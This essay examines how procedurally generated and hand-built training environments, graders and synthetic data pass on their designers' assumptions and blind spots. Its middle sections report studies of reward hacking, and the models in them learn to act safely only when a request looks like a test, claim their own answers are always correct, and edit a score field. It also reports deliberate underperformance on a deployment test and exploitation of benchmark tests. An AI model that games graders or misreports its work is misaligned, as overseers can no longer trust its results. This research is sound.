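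The designer chooses the measures as well as the generator. *The Right Variety* (Withington and Tokarchuk, 2023) points out that a plot can show plenty of variety on two measures while every level is alike on a third. Researchers rarely justify their choice of measures, and many reuse linearity and leniency. An empty area of the plot also doesn't necessarily reveal a limit of the generator, because some combinations of scores are impossible for any level. Withington and Tokarchuk propose criteria for choosing a pair of measures, one of which favours pairs that account for most of the variety in the other measures. They ranked more than 150 pairs this way on levels for a Mario game. This makes the choice less arbitrary, but the ranking can only include measures that somebody has already proposed.

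A plot of the coin's position in CoinRun, as a fraction of the level's length, would have shown every point at one edge. Anyone would have noticed this immediately, but a researcher would be unlikely to make the plot without already wondering about the coin's position.

### Algorithms that choose the levels

A generator that draws levels at random spends much of its time on ones that teach nothing. Some algorithms search for useful levels instead. POET, from Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, trains two-legged simulated walkers on obstacle courses. It starts with one walker on flat ground and repeats a cycle:

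1. It randomly alters the settings of courses that a walker can already cross.
2. It discards new courses that are much too easy or too hard, and gives priority to those least like the earlier ones.
3. It trains a separate walker on each course, and regularly tries walkers on one another's courses.

Swapping walkers between courses mattered a great deal. One walker had learned to shuffle over flat ground in a crouch. A copy of it, training on a course with stumps, had to stand up to jump them. When POET moved that copy back to the flat course, it became faster and more efficient than the original could with the same amount of training. POET also solved courses that direct training could not. On three of them, the best directly trained walkers scored between 14 and 40, while success required 230.

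A few numbers define a POET course: stump height, gap width, step height, number of steps and roughness. Each has a maximum, and Wang and colleagues say that the system can eventually "max out" the difficulty. None of the numbers represents ice, a headwind or a low ceiling, so no sequence of alterations will produce one. Wang and colleagues suggest richer encodings that could allow arbitrarily complex courses. These would remove the limits on shape but would not by themselves add wind.

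PAIRED, from Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, selects levels by regret, the difference between the best possible score on a level and the score that the agent gets. Nobody knows the best possible score in advance, so PAIRED trains a second agent, the antagonist, and uses its score as a stand-in. A third program, the adversary, builds the levels and earns more when the antagonist beats the main agent by more. With some invented scores:

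| Maze | Main agent | Antagonist | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Goal walled off completely | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long winding corridor | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

PAIRED's adversary builds a corridor that is hard but possible to get through, whereas an adversary rewarded only when the main agent fails would wall off the goal. As the main agent improves, PAIRED's adversary has to build something harder. Agents trained this way did better on unfamiliar mazes than agents trained on random or worst-case levels.

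Regret also bears directly on the coin problem. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) considers a mouse in a maze whose cheese is usually in the corner. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training levels in which going to the corner is wrong, with scores between 0 and 1. A mouse that always heads for the corner and is otherwise perfect scores at most $\alpha$ below the best possible average. Real training stops within some margin $\varepsilon$ of that best average. If $\alpha$ is 0.01 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.02, training can stop with a mouse that always heads for the corner.

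An adversary that maximises regret would give this mouse only levels with the cheese elsewhere, however rare those levels were in the original mix. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy's worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest achievable, its score is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible on any mix of levels the generator can produce. In their grid-world experiments, regret-based methods resisted goal misgeneralisation better than domain randomisation did, but sometimes still failed.

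Regret is therefore a good remedy for misweighting, but it does nothing for omissions, because the proof covers only levels the generator can produce. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that training can include the revealing levels and that the grader scores them correctly. PAIRED has the same limit, since the developer chooses the free parameters and the adversary only sets their values. If the parameters are wall positions, the adversary can build any arrangement of walls but nothing else. PAIRED also has a weakness in how it estimates regret, because it uses the antagonist's score in place of the best possible score. Suppose the adversary can move the coin, but both agents have learned to run right. Both run past the moved coin and score zero, so the measured regret is zero, and the adversary gains nothing by moving the coin until the antagonist happens to pick it up.

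### Environments written by language models

Language models can now write the rules of an environment as well as choose its settings. *Generalizable End-to-End Tool-Use RL with Synthetic CodeGym* (Du, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes CodeGym, which converts programming-contest problems into practice for agents that use software tools. In one problem, the task is to find the number in a sorted list that is closest to a target. In the converted version, the agent can't see the list. It has one tool that returns the list's length and the target, another that returns the number at a single position, and a third that submits an answer.

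Since a language model does the conversion and makes mistakes, the pipeline checks the results. It discards environments that crash or run too slowly. It runs the original solution on test inputs to get the right answers, then has a language model write ten programs that use only the environment's tools. If at least one program gets every answer right, the environment counts as solvable. Further filters remove environments with fewer than four tools, tasks that need fewer than 10 or more than 256 tool calls, and tasks that a mid-sized model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, solved more than once in four attempts. This leaves about 13,000 environments with more than 80,000 tasks.

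These checks establish that the environments work and that the tasks are hard enough, but they can't test the programming contest's assumptions that the problem statement is complete, that there is a definite right answer, and that the data don't change while the program runs. The conversion would not add a customer who changes the requirements halfway through. The grader checks only the final answer, so an agent that reached it recklessly would get full marks. The contest designers had good reasons for these choices, and the conversion carries them into thousands of environments.

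Even so, the training raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's score on τ-Bench, a customer-service benchmark, by 8.7 percentage points. This is much better evidence that the training helps on other tasks than a score on more CodeGym tasks would be, because different people wrote the contest problems and the benchmark. But an average gain doesn't show which kinds of customer request the model still handles badly.

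*Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, an overview from 2026, describes many similar systems. In one of them, Agent World Model, a language model starts from a handful of scenario descriptions and designs a database, the tools that act on it, the tasks and the checks. If the code fails to run, the model receives the error message and tries again. More than 85% of environments build on the first try, and the system has produced 1,000 of them. It grades an attempt by comparing the database before and after, with help from a language-model judge. The language model, rather than a human author, now largely determines what a shop or a booking system contains, and it may leave out the same things each time. According to the overview, adding environments improved results steeply at first and then much less, both for Agent World Model and for a newer system, Agent-World. This could be because the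 environments are repetitive, but it could also reflect a limit on what the trained model can learn or the benchmark can measure.

The filters can also introduce gaps. Endless Terminals, a 2026 system that generates command-line tasks, has a leading model attempt each task 16 times and discards the task if every attempt fails. This removes about half of the tasks that survived the earlier checks. Many of them are surely broken, but the filter also tends to remove sound tasks that the model is worst at, because it can't distinguish them from broken ones. If the model solves a sound task 5% of the time, for example, the chance that it fails all 16 attempts is $0.95^{16}$, or about 44%.

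Newer systems use an agent's failures to generate new tasks. After each round of training in Agent-World, a second agent identifies the environments where the trained agent did worst and writes guidelines for new tasks. The trained agent's scores rose over successive rounds. Like POET and PAIRED, Agent-World finds weak spots among the environments it has. The overview recommends also comparing scores on generated tasks with scores on a separate benchmark, because a large gap suggests that the generated version of a skill is "a simplified caricature of the real thing".

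Another approach starts with material that nobody made for training. SWE-smith takes real software projects and introduces bugs for an agent to fix. The projects contain odd file layouts, old workarounds and undocumented conventions that no environment designer would have thought to invent. To make sure each bug is real, SWE-smith keeps it only if it makes at least one of the project's tests fail. Bugs that those tests miss therefore never become training tasks.

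## How do hand-built environments for language models carry their authors' assumptions?

AI companies also buy environments that people build one at a time. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in this market, which operates largely in private. The builders include specialised startups, teams inside the AI labs, and data suppliers such as Mercor and Surge, which used to sell mainly human-labelled examples. Contracts are often worth six or seven figures a quarter. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, a good copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost around $300,000, and a single task usually costs $200 to $2,000. In September 2025 *The Information* reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

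Cheaper copies of an application such as Slack generally leave out more of the original. One lab researcher complained to Barber and Denain that "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website", which means having a model write it with little checking. Another wondered how to make sure contractors weren't just using language models to write the tasks. If they are, some of the assumptions come from the model. Builders also sell the same environment to several labs, since an exclusive deal costs four to five times as much, so one contractor's mistaken idea of how expense reports work could end up in several competing models.

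Each environment has a sandbox, the software the model acts in, often packaged as a container with its own files and programs. A task adds a prompt and a grader. A copy of Excel can support hundreds of tasks, so an error in the copy affects all of them. Coding sandboxes often hold only one task each, because it is easy to set up another.

### From specification to reward

Suppose a contractor builds a coding task from a small online shop's billing software, with the prompt "Refunds are wrong when the order had a discount. Fix them." The contractor has in mind a customer who bought a $60 lamp and a $40 clock with $10 off, paid $90, and returned the clock. Splitting the discount in proportion to price gives a refund of $36. But a shop could just as reasonably recalculate the order without the clock. The lamp alone would have cost $50 after the discount, so the refund would be $40. The prompt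 doesn't specify which rule to use because the contractor only thought of one.

The contractor next builds the sandbox by copying the shop's code as it stood on one day and writing a script that fills the database with fifty orders. Every order totals $100 and has $10 off, and every address is complete. Auriel W, in *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, lists overly clean data among the common faults of such environments, because real records have typos and missing fields. Auriel W has worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models and has spent five years reading records of what models do in training.

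The contractor also assumes that the sandbox works. Auriel W describes a simulated customer database that returned data that was several minutes old when the database was busy. A sales agent made sensible decisions based on the old data, lost reward for them, and learned to avoid the correct procedure.

The choice of tools carries assumptions too. For example, a model working on a shop's software might get a command line and a file editor but no way to ask the owner which refund rule applies. The model then practices guessing where a good engineer would ask. If the sandbox also has a script for resetting the database, which no real shop would offer, the model may learn to depend on it.

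To build the grader, the contractor fixes the bug and writes tests that this fix passes. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Three possible fixes would fare as follows:

| Fix | Refund for the clock | Tests | In the real shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the discount in proportion to price | $36 | pass | right if the shop uses this rule |
| Recalculate the order without the clock | $40 | fail | right if the shop uses this rule |
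| Always refund 90% of the item's price | $36 | pass | wrong for most orders |

Even the contractor's own fix has a fault that the tests miss, because no test returns a whole order item by item. If someone buys three $20 items with $10 off and returns them one at a time, each refund rounds to $16.67, and the shop pays back $50.01 on an order that cost $50.

Before using a task, the lab checks its difficulty. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. A success is supposed to prove that the task is possible, but an attempt that passed by cheating would also count as a success.

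### What a test suite gets wrong

A test suite can reject correct work and accept incorrect work. Let $p$ be the chance that an attempt is correct, $a$ the chance that the tests accept an incorrect attempt, and $r$ the chance that they reject a correct one. The share of rewarded attempts that are actually wrong is

$$\frac{(1-p)\,a}{(1-p)\,a + p\,(1-r)}.$$

Suppose a grader passes 2% of wrong attempts ($a = 0.02$) and rejects 20% of correct ones ($r = 0.2$). If the model is right half the time, about 2% of the rewarded attempts are wrong. If it is right 3% of the time, about 45% of them are wrong. Labs want hard tasks because a model learns nothing from a task it always passes, but a slightly lenient grader does the most damage on hard tasks. Training then makes the kinds of wrong attempts that passed more common, which raises $a$.

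Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently said that the most important quality of an environment is resistance to reward hacking, which is earning reward without doing what the task was for. One mentioned models that found the fix in a project's later history, which the builder had left in the sandbox. A founder said that checking a grader for such loopholes takes "many many iterations".

The best figures on grader error come from benchmarks, which often have the same design as training tasks. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model gets a bug report and the code, and its change must pass hidden tests from the project's own fix. In 2024, three expert engineers reviewed each problem to remove unfair ones. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 problems that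 its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Those 82 problems, about 16% of the whole benchmark, had all passed the 2024 review.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one problem was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the request never mentioned, so a working solution with any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the request left out. One project had fixed three bugs together, but the benchmark's author copied the description of only one and kept the tests for all three. Another 5.1% had other faults.

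These tests worked well for their original purpose. A project's developers write them to check one particular change, usually after discussing it at length. Whoever turns the change into a task assumes that the bug report and the tests describe the same job.

The engineers looked at problems that o3 often failed, so they were well placed to find tests that rejected correct work. They would never have seen a problem whose tests always accepted incorrect work, because it would have looked solved. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a later audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark that the company had recommended as a replacement. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. This time the reviewers also looked for tests that let incomplete fixes through. Human engineers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4% of the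 benchmark's tasks, while a review led by AI agents put the figure at 4.1%.

By the audit's figures, models also passed many of the broken tasks. The best pass rate on the 731 public tasks was 80.3%, which leaves about 144 failures. The agent-led review found 200 broken tasks and the human review found 249, so the best model passed at least 56 broken tasks by the first count and 105 by the second. Lenient tests could explain some of these passes, and good guesses about what the tests required or memories of the published fix could explain others. In the audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible. On one of them, it recalled a parameter the task hadn't asked for from the project's release notes, and its written reasoning included the line "Hidden tests will check new behavior."

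### Flaws that researchers plant

To study how training responds to a flaw, researchers can build one in. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, which a team led by Pin-Yu Chen of IBM Research presented in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference, trained language models in four environments with deliberate loopholes. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes them:

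- Models received harmful and harmless requests written in different styles, so that the style could reveal whether a request looked like a test. They learned to behave safely when it did and unsafely when it didn't.
- Models answered questions and then reported whether their own answers were correct. When audits were rare, they learned to report that they were always right.
- Models wrote summaries, and the grader counted overlapping words. They learned to raise the overlap at the expense of useful summaries.
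- Models submitted code in a structured file that also had an editable field for the score. They learned to change the score.

The models learned to cheat without being told to. In some cases their ordinary performance scores stayed level or improved while the cheating spread, so a developer watching those scores would not have noticed a problem. Student models trained on a cheating model's output also cheated more. In several cases, habits learned through reinforcement learning were harder to remove than the same habits copied from a teacher model. In its article, IBM Research describes the exploits as behaving like general skills, but the researchers write more cautiously in the study's abstract that the exploits transfer "in structured but limited ways".

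In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) ran a similar test with the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small puzzles from 2017 that they converted to text. In the puzzles with a planted flaw, the agent receives an observed reward, while a hidden score measures what the designer wanted. In Boat Race, the agent earns points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, but the hidden score tracks progress around the course. In Absent Supervisor, taking a shortcut lowers the observed reward only when a supervisor is present, but always lowers the hidden score.

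They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, which are small by 2026 standards. The untrained models scored close to the minimum on both measures, so the gaps in this table came from training:

| Puzzle and model size | Observed reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| Boat Race, 7 and 14 billion | about 22 | near 0 |
| Absent Supervisor, 7 billion (two of three runs) | about 25 | about 10 |
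| Absent Supervisor, 14 billion | about 40 | about 25 |

In Boat Race, the models were competent enough to find the nearest source of points immediately, but they then kept stepping back and forth over that single arrow. An agent that completes laps can reach a hidden score of about 50, but the models never tried a full lap, so training had no completed laps to reinforce. Çağatan and Zhao call this an exploration failure.

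The obvious remedies failed. Scoring individual steps instead of whole attempts changed nothing. In Absent Supervisor, a prompt that encouraged exploration delayed the shortcut but didn't prevent it. Showing the model its last ten steps instead of two didn't prevent it either. A small bonus for randomness had no effect on the exploits, and a bonus ten times larger made the output nonsensical. Larger models still got stuck in Boat Race's loop, though the 14-billion-parameter runs on Boat Race and Absent Supervisor stopped before training had fully settled.

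The results before training are weaker evidence of gaming, because the prompts didn't describe the goal or the reward rules. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct, a much larger model, to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which reasons at length before acting, scored 48 without that instruction.

In both studies, the researchers could count the cheating because they knew where the flaw was. Boat Race has a hidden score because someone foresaw that an agent might go back and forth. The contractor in the refund example has no hidden score for returns made one item at a time. The experiments are good evidence that ordinary training often finds a loophole it can reach, but they don't show how many loopholes an environment has. IBM Research advises builders to avoid hidden correlations, but this is easier with correlations that the builders planted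 themselves.

The Gridworlds study also found two problems that nobody had deliberately built in. In Island Navigation, the observed reward and the hidden score are identical, but smaller models learned to walk into the water. They had apparently mistaken it for the goal, since reaching either one ends the episode. Each step subtracts a point, so drowning quickly scored better than wandering. In a puzzle about accepting shutdown, Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned a misleadingly excellent hidden score because it mistook the tile that shuts it down for an object to collect. Çağatan and Zhao found both problems by reading what the models had done.

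### When a model can tell that it is practising

The addresses in the contractor's fifty orders probably all come from one template. The same practitioner, Auriel, reports in the essay *Your Data Screams "This Is a Simulation" and the Model Acts Accordingly* that models readily notice such patterns, including email addresses at nonsense domains or the same three-service server configuration copied into every scenario. According to Auriel, a model that recognises a simulation may search the web for the answer, play to the grading rubric, or make very little effort.

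In the ambulance example, the car received the same input in two situations that called for different actions. Templated data is likely to cause the opposite problem, because the model receives different inputs in situations that the designer meant to be the same. If every customer in training has an obviously fake address, training rewards or corrects only the model's behaviour with fake customers. The model may well treat real customers the same way, but training does not ensure that it will. This could also help the designer, since a bad habit learned with fake customers might not carry over to real ones.

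In the ICML study's game with different writing styles, models learned to act differently depending on a superficial cue, which confirms part of this account. However, that game contained both styles and rewarded models for distinguishing them, whereas Auriel describes training data that all look fake. Auriel's essay gives no rates and doesn't compare realistic and templated versions of a task, so it is useful testimony about what happens but weak evidence about how often or why.

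It is easy to misjudge why a model behaves as it does in a test. Gerson and Aditya, who built more than 20 environments for studying models' motives, examined a test in which a model reads that it will not be deployed if it scores above 50% in arithmetic. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs, although it could get nearly everything right. In its reasoning, R1 often quoted a sentence from the instructions, "We want to determine whether you can be deployed", and concluded that the user wanted a low score, even though the low scores look like self-protection.

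When Gerson and Aditya reworded the setup, the rate of deliberate underperformance fell from 60.5% to 4.2% for R1 and from 31.6% to zero for OpenAI's o3. They attribute the behaviour entirely to confusion about what the user wanted. The rewording also made the warning less prominent, which may have contributed to the drop. Either way, a few lines of the designers' text produced most of the effect. In another of their environments, the program for a guessing game revealed which file held the answer. Some models read the file, and Gerson and Aditya point out that a model might reasonably assume such an unlikely leak was part of the puzzle.

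Auriel recommends filling environments with real brand guidelines, realistic server configurations and messy data. This should remove the clumsiest cues, though builders can only remove the cues they notice.

### Do many environments average out the errors?

A lab might reply that none of this matters much at scale. If it trains on thousands of environments from hundreds of contractors, one contractor's refund rule has little influence. To see when this works, write the reward for behaviour $x$ in environment $i$ as

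$$R_i(x) = R(x) + b(x) + u_i(x),$$

where $R$ is the reward the designers intended, $b$ is an error that all the environments share, and $u_i$ is an error peculiar to environment $i$. Averaged over $N$ environments, the $u_i$ terms tend to cancel if they are independent and as often positive as negative, and what remains of them shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$. The shared error $b$ doesn't shrink at all. If every task is complete when the model receives it, and no task lets the model ask a question, a million more such tasks won't teach it to ask.

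Averaging also assumes that the model behaves the same way in every environment. A model that can recognise the contractor's shop can learn that shop's quirks and use them only there, so the individual errors never cancel. The templates that let a model recognise a simulation can also let it tell one simulation from another.

Training in a variety of environments may even encourage a worse habit, which is working out what the grader will reward and then doing that. Suppose a lab has enough computing power for 100,000 training attempts. If it runs them all in one environment, a trick that works only there has 100,000 chances of being reinforced. If it spreads them evenly over 1,000 environments, each local trick has 100 chances, but a strategy that works everywhere, as this one does, still has 100,000.

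Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. Similarly, in an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking could start out very rare and still dominate after training if the environments were diverse enough. For reward-seeking to still dominate, each tenfold drop in its starting probability required multiplying the diversity by about the same factor.

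Reward-seeking works in every environment, but so do many good habits. A reader of *Physics of RL* noted that arithmetic generalises well without being a form of reward-seeking, and the same is true of reading instructions carefully. Grader error gives reward-seeking its edge over honest work. When every grader is correct, satisfying the grader and doing the job earn the same reward, much as running right and fetching the coin did in CoinRun. If 5% of tasks have a grader that accepts a shortcut, and honest work fails on those tasks, a model that looks for shortcuts can score up to five percentage points higher than one that works honestly. This gain doesn't depend on the number of tasks, so adding environments of the same quality doesn't reduce it, but improving the graders does.

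The evidence from real models is mixed. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI used invented documents to teach versions of o3 from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run that their grader rewarded one thing while their users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader rewarded. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models were trained differently, so the results don't contradict each other, but reinforcement learning evidently doesn't turn every model into a reward seeker.

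## What does synthetic data inherit from the prompts and models that produce it?

Models also learn by imitating examples of good answers, which are now often generated by another model. Even when there is no sandbox or reward to get wrong, the developer still decides what to ask for, which model to use, and which answers to keep.

A typical pipeline starts with a list of seed topics. A program inserts each topic into a prompt template, a generating model responds many times, and a filter discards what looks bad. Yu, Zhuang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator*, had ChatGPT write news articles in this way, then used them to train a small classifier that sorts real *New York Times* articles by topic. Their filter worked on the subtopics in the prompts rather than on the finished articles. Every stage could leave something out:

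| Stage | What the researchers used | What it can remove |
|---|---|---|
| Seed topics | 26 categories of news | stories that fit no category |
| Prompt template | a length of 30–80 or 100–150 words | full-length articles |
| Generating model | ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) | places and people it seldom writes about |
| Filter | no subtopic that also fits a similar category | stories that belong to two categories |

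The filter raised the classifier's accuracy by about one percentage point. But it would reject the effect of trade tariffs on manufacturers as a subtopic of "economy" because it also fits "international business", even though newspapers print a lot of stories about tariffs.

### Asking for variety

With a plain template that named only the topic, about 68% of the generated articles were set in North America and 0.7% in Africa, according to a classifier that guessed each article's location. Real *New York Times* articles also lean heavily towards North America, but the two skews didn't always match. Real tennis stories were set in North America far more often than in Oceania, while generated ones were set in Oceania more often than in North America.

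Yu and colleagues then added named attributes to the prompt. They asked ChatGPT which features of a news article matter, and it listed subtopic, length, location, reader group, style and time. They kept four of these, collected possible values for each, and drew a random combination for every article, from 600 combinations per topic. They did the same for three other kinds of text. The table gives the accuracy on real text of classifiers trained on each kind of data:

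| Training data | News | Amazon reviews | Reddit | StackExchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real text | 83.8% | 82.2% | 84.2% | 67.6% |
| Generated, with attributes | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.3% | 49.0% |
| Generated, plain template | 75.5% | 57.3% | 53.5% | 42.9% |

Adding attributes to the prompts helped everywhere but barely reduced some kinds of narrowness, such as limited vocabulary. The real news articles used about 70,800 different words, the articles generated without attributes 20,600, and those generated with them 21,400. These numbers are out of date, since ChatGPT writes much better today than it did in 2023. Like domain randomisation, the method varies a setting only if somebody lists it. ChatGPT listed reader group and time as attributes, but neither was on the final list.

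### Keeping the best fifth

Suppose a developer asks a model 1,000 times what to do about a smoke alarm that chirps once a minute. The model recommends changing the battery in 950 answers. In the other 50, it recommends checking the date on the back of the alarm, because an alarm at the end of its life can chirp too and a new battery won't make it safe. Both kinds of answer are valid. A judge model scores them all out of ten, and the developer keeps the best 200.

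Suppose the scores for both kinds of answer follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, but the battery answers average 7 and the date answers average 6 because the judge scores the familiar advice slightly higher. The cut-off then falls at about 7.8. About 21% of the battery answers clear it but only 3.5% of the date answers, so the training set has 198 battery answers and 2 date answers, and the date answers' share drops from 5% to 1%. If the gap is two points instead of one, the expected number of surviving date answers is 0.13, and about seven times in eight none survive.

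All 200 surviving answers are good, so reading them won't reveal the problem. The developer could keep the best fifth of each kind, which would save ten date answers, but only after somebody noticed that there were two kinds.

Models that judge answers do seem to be least reliable when people rate the answers about equally or disagree about them. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended requests and compared the averages with scores from language models, judge models and reward models (models trained to predict human ratings). The scores matched the human averages much less closely for these two groups of answers. Part of that drop is arithmetic, since any two sets of scores correlate less when the items are nearly equal in quality. But a filter still has to rank those answers, and its ranking has little to do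 with what people value.

### How alike are different models' answers?

Jiang and colleagues tested how much a developer could widen the range of answers by using several generating models. They took 100 open-ended requests from real users' chats and had more than 70 models answer each one 50 times, at settings that allow plenty of randomness. They converted every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how closely pairs of answers matched, with 1 as a perfect match.

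When a single model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth, two versions of the Qwen model produced the same nine words, beginning "Empower Your Journey". When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, the answers seemed to form two groups on a plot, one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers.

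Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, think this overstates the case. The original study compared its results only with the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, about 0.11, which any two answers to the same request will exceed. Schaeffer and colleagues measured pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and between 20% and 32% of those pairs also scored above 0.8. In the original data, about 61% of same-request pairs did, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, so there is still a real effect, but it is smaller. Nobody has yet collected a matched set of human answers. People have been comparing time to a river since Heraclitus, so a human sample might be fairly repetitive too.

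They also relabelled the time metaphors from 43 of the original models by what each compared time to. Rivers appeared in 90.2% of the answers, thieves in 4.5% and weaving in 3.3%, followed by a long tail of other comparisons. This is better for dataset builders than finding only two clusters would be, because the models can produce unusual metaphors but do so too rarely. In a separate test with 15 newer models, prompts that asked for something less obvious reduced the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a labelling model could classify, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

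### Training on generated data again and again

Generated text also enters the training data of later models, whose output then trains still later ones. The models can gradually degrade as a result, which is called model collapse. *ForTIFAI* (2025) attributes it to the limits of any model trained on finite data and to word-selection methods that favour likely sequences, both of which make rare cases less common in the generated text.

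Finite data alone can turn a misweighted kind of answer into a missing one. Suppose a kind of answer has a true frequency of 1 in 1,000, and each generation of model trains on 1,000 examples drawn from the one before and reproduces the frequencies in its training data exactly. The chance that the first draw contains no such answer is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. Then the next model gives it a probability of zero, and no later generation can bring it back. If the answer survives, it runs a similar risk in the next round. The chance that it has vanished is about 73% after five generations and 84% after ten.

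Larger samples make rare answers much less likely to disappear. With 100,000 examples per generation, the first draw would contain about 100 of the rare answers, and losing them all within ten generations would be extremely unlikely. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, proved similar results for simple distributions, where forgetting is slow if the samples are large. Real language models also generalise, so they may still give a small probability to an answer that is missing from the data.

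In the best-known result, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) showed that repeated training on generated data causes collapse. *Anchored or Drifting* (2026) summarises this as the loss of the original distribution's tails. Later researchers pointed out that the collapse depends heavily on discarding the old data. For example, a very simple model might estimate an average from $n$ real measurements, each with variance $\sigma^2$, so that its estimate has an error variance of $\sigma^2/n$. It then generates $n$ new measurements around that estimate for the next generation to learn from.

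If each generation uses only the latest batch, it adds another $\sigma^2/n$ of error, so after $k$ generations the total is $k\sigma^2/n$, which grows without limit. If each generation instead pools all the batches so far, including the real one, the newest batch is only $1/k$ of the pool and adds only $\sigma^2/(k^2 n)$. The total is then

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\cdots+\frac{1}{k^2}\right) < \frac{\pi^2}{6}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

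After ten generations, the error variance is 10 times the original if new data replace the old and 1.55 times if the data accumulate. With accumulation, it never passes 1.65 times, or π²/6, the limit named in the title of *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024). *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that accumulating data avoids collapse rather than merely delaying it. This holds even though the real data's share of the pool shrinks towards zero, as *Position* (2025), a paper on what "model collapse" means, points out.

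*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict this, proving that collapse generally persists in mixed data unless the synthetic share shrinks to zero. The disagreement is partly about what counts as collapse. That paper compares a mixture with the same number of real examples and finds that the mixture does worse. An error that levels off at 1.65 times the original is also permanently worse, even though it stops growing. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) finds that accumulation works for sufficiently well-behaved models, but that others can still collapse badly.

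Keeping the real data is an easy safeguard, but it protects only the cases that the data contain. Languages with little text online are therefore less protected, and *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) cites an argument that they may suffer model collapse earlier and more severely than others.

### Traits that no example shows

Generated data can also pass on a trait that appears nowhere in the text. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In the set-up described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a teacher model is told to love cats and then continues lists of three-digit numbers. A filter removes everything except the numbers. A student model trained on those lists becomes more likely to say cats when asked for its favourite animal.

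Cloud and colleagues' explanation relies on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small amount $\Delta$, and let $J$ describe how the model's outputs on the training prompts change as its weights change. If the student is trained to match the teacher's outputs using squared error and step size $\eta$, one step moves its weights by roughly $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$. The component of that step in the teacher's direction is proportional to $\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2$, which can't be negative whatever the prompts are about. So one small step of training on the teacher's numbers doesn't move the student away from the teacher, though it isn't guaranteed to transfer any particular trait.

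The effect can be fragile. Nief and colleagues mostly trained students with LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. The size of this addition is called its rank. In one test, a Qwen student without the training answered "wolf" 8.9% of the time. After training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, this rose to 50.4% at rank 32, but only to 9.1% at rank 4 and 10.3% at rank 512. Removing the standing instruction at the start of every training example cut the rank-32 figure to 12.9%. When they trained all of the weights, the effect disappeared.

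*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found subliminal learning when training all the weights of a small model, Pythia-160M. It also found a much weaker effect between models with different starting weights, training data and architectures. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of runs beat every control run, and the median gain among those runs was 35 percentage points. When starting weights and data order both differed, 19% of runs beat every control, with a median gain of 0.8 points. The strongest results between different Pythia models often required so much training that the student's general language ability suffered.

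Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies as in those lists. In Pythia, this preserved 40% to 92% of the effect, so the students were apparently learning a good deal from how often the teacher used each number. In OLMo, another family of models, it preserved only 5% to 36%.

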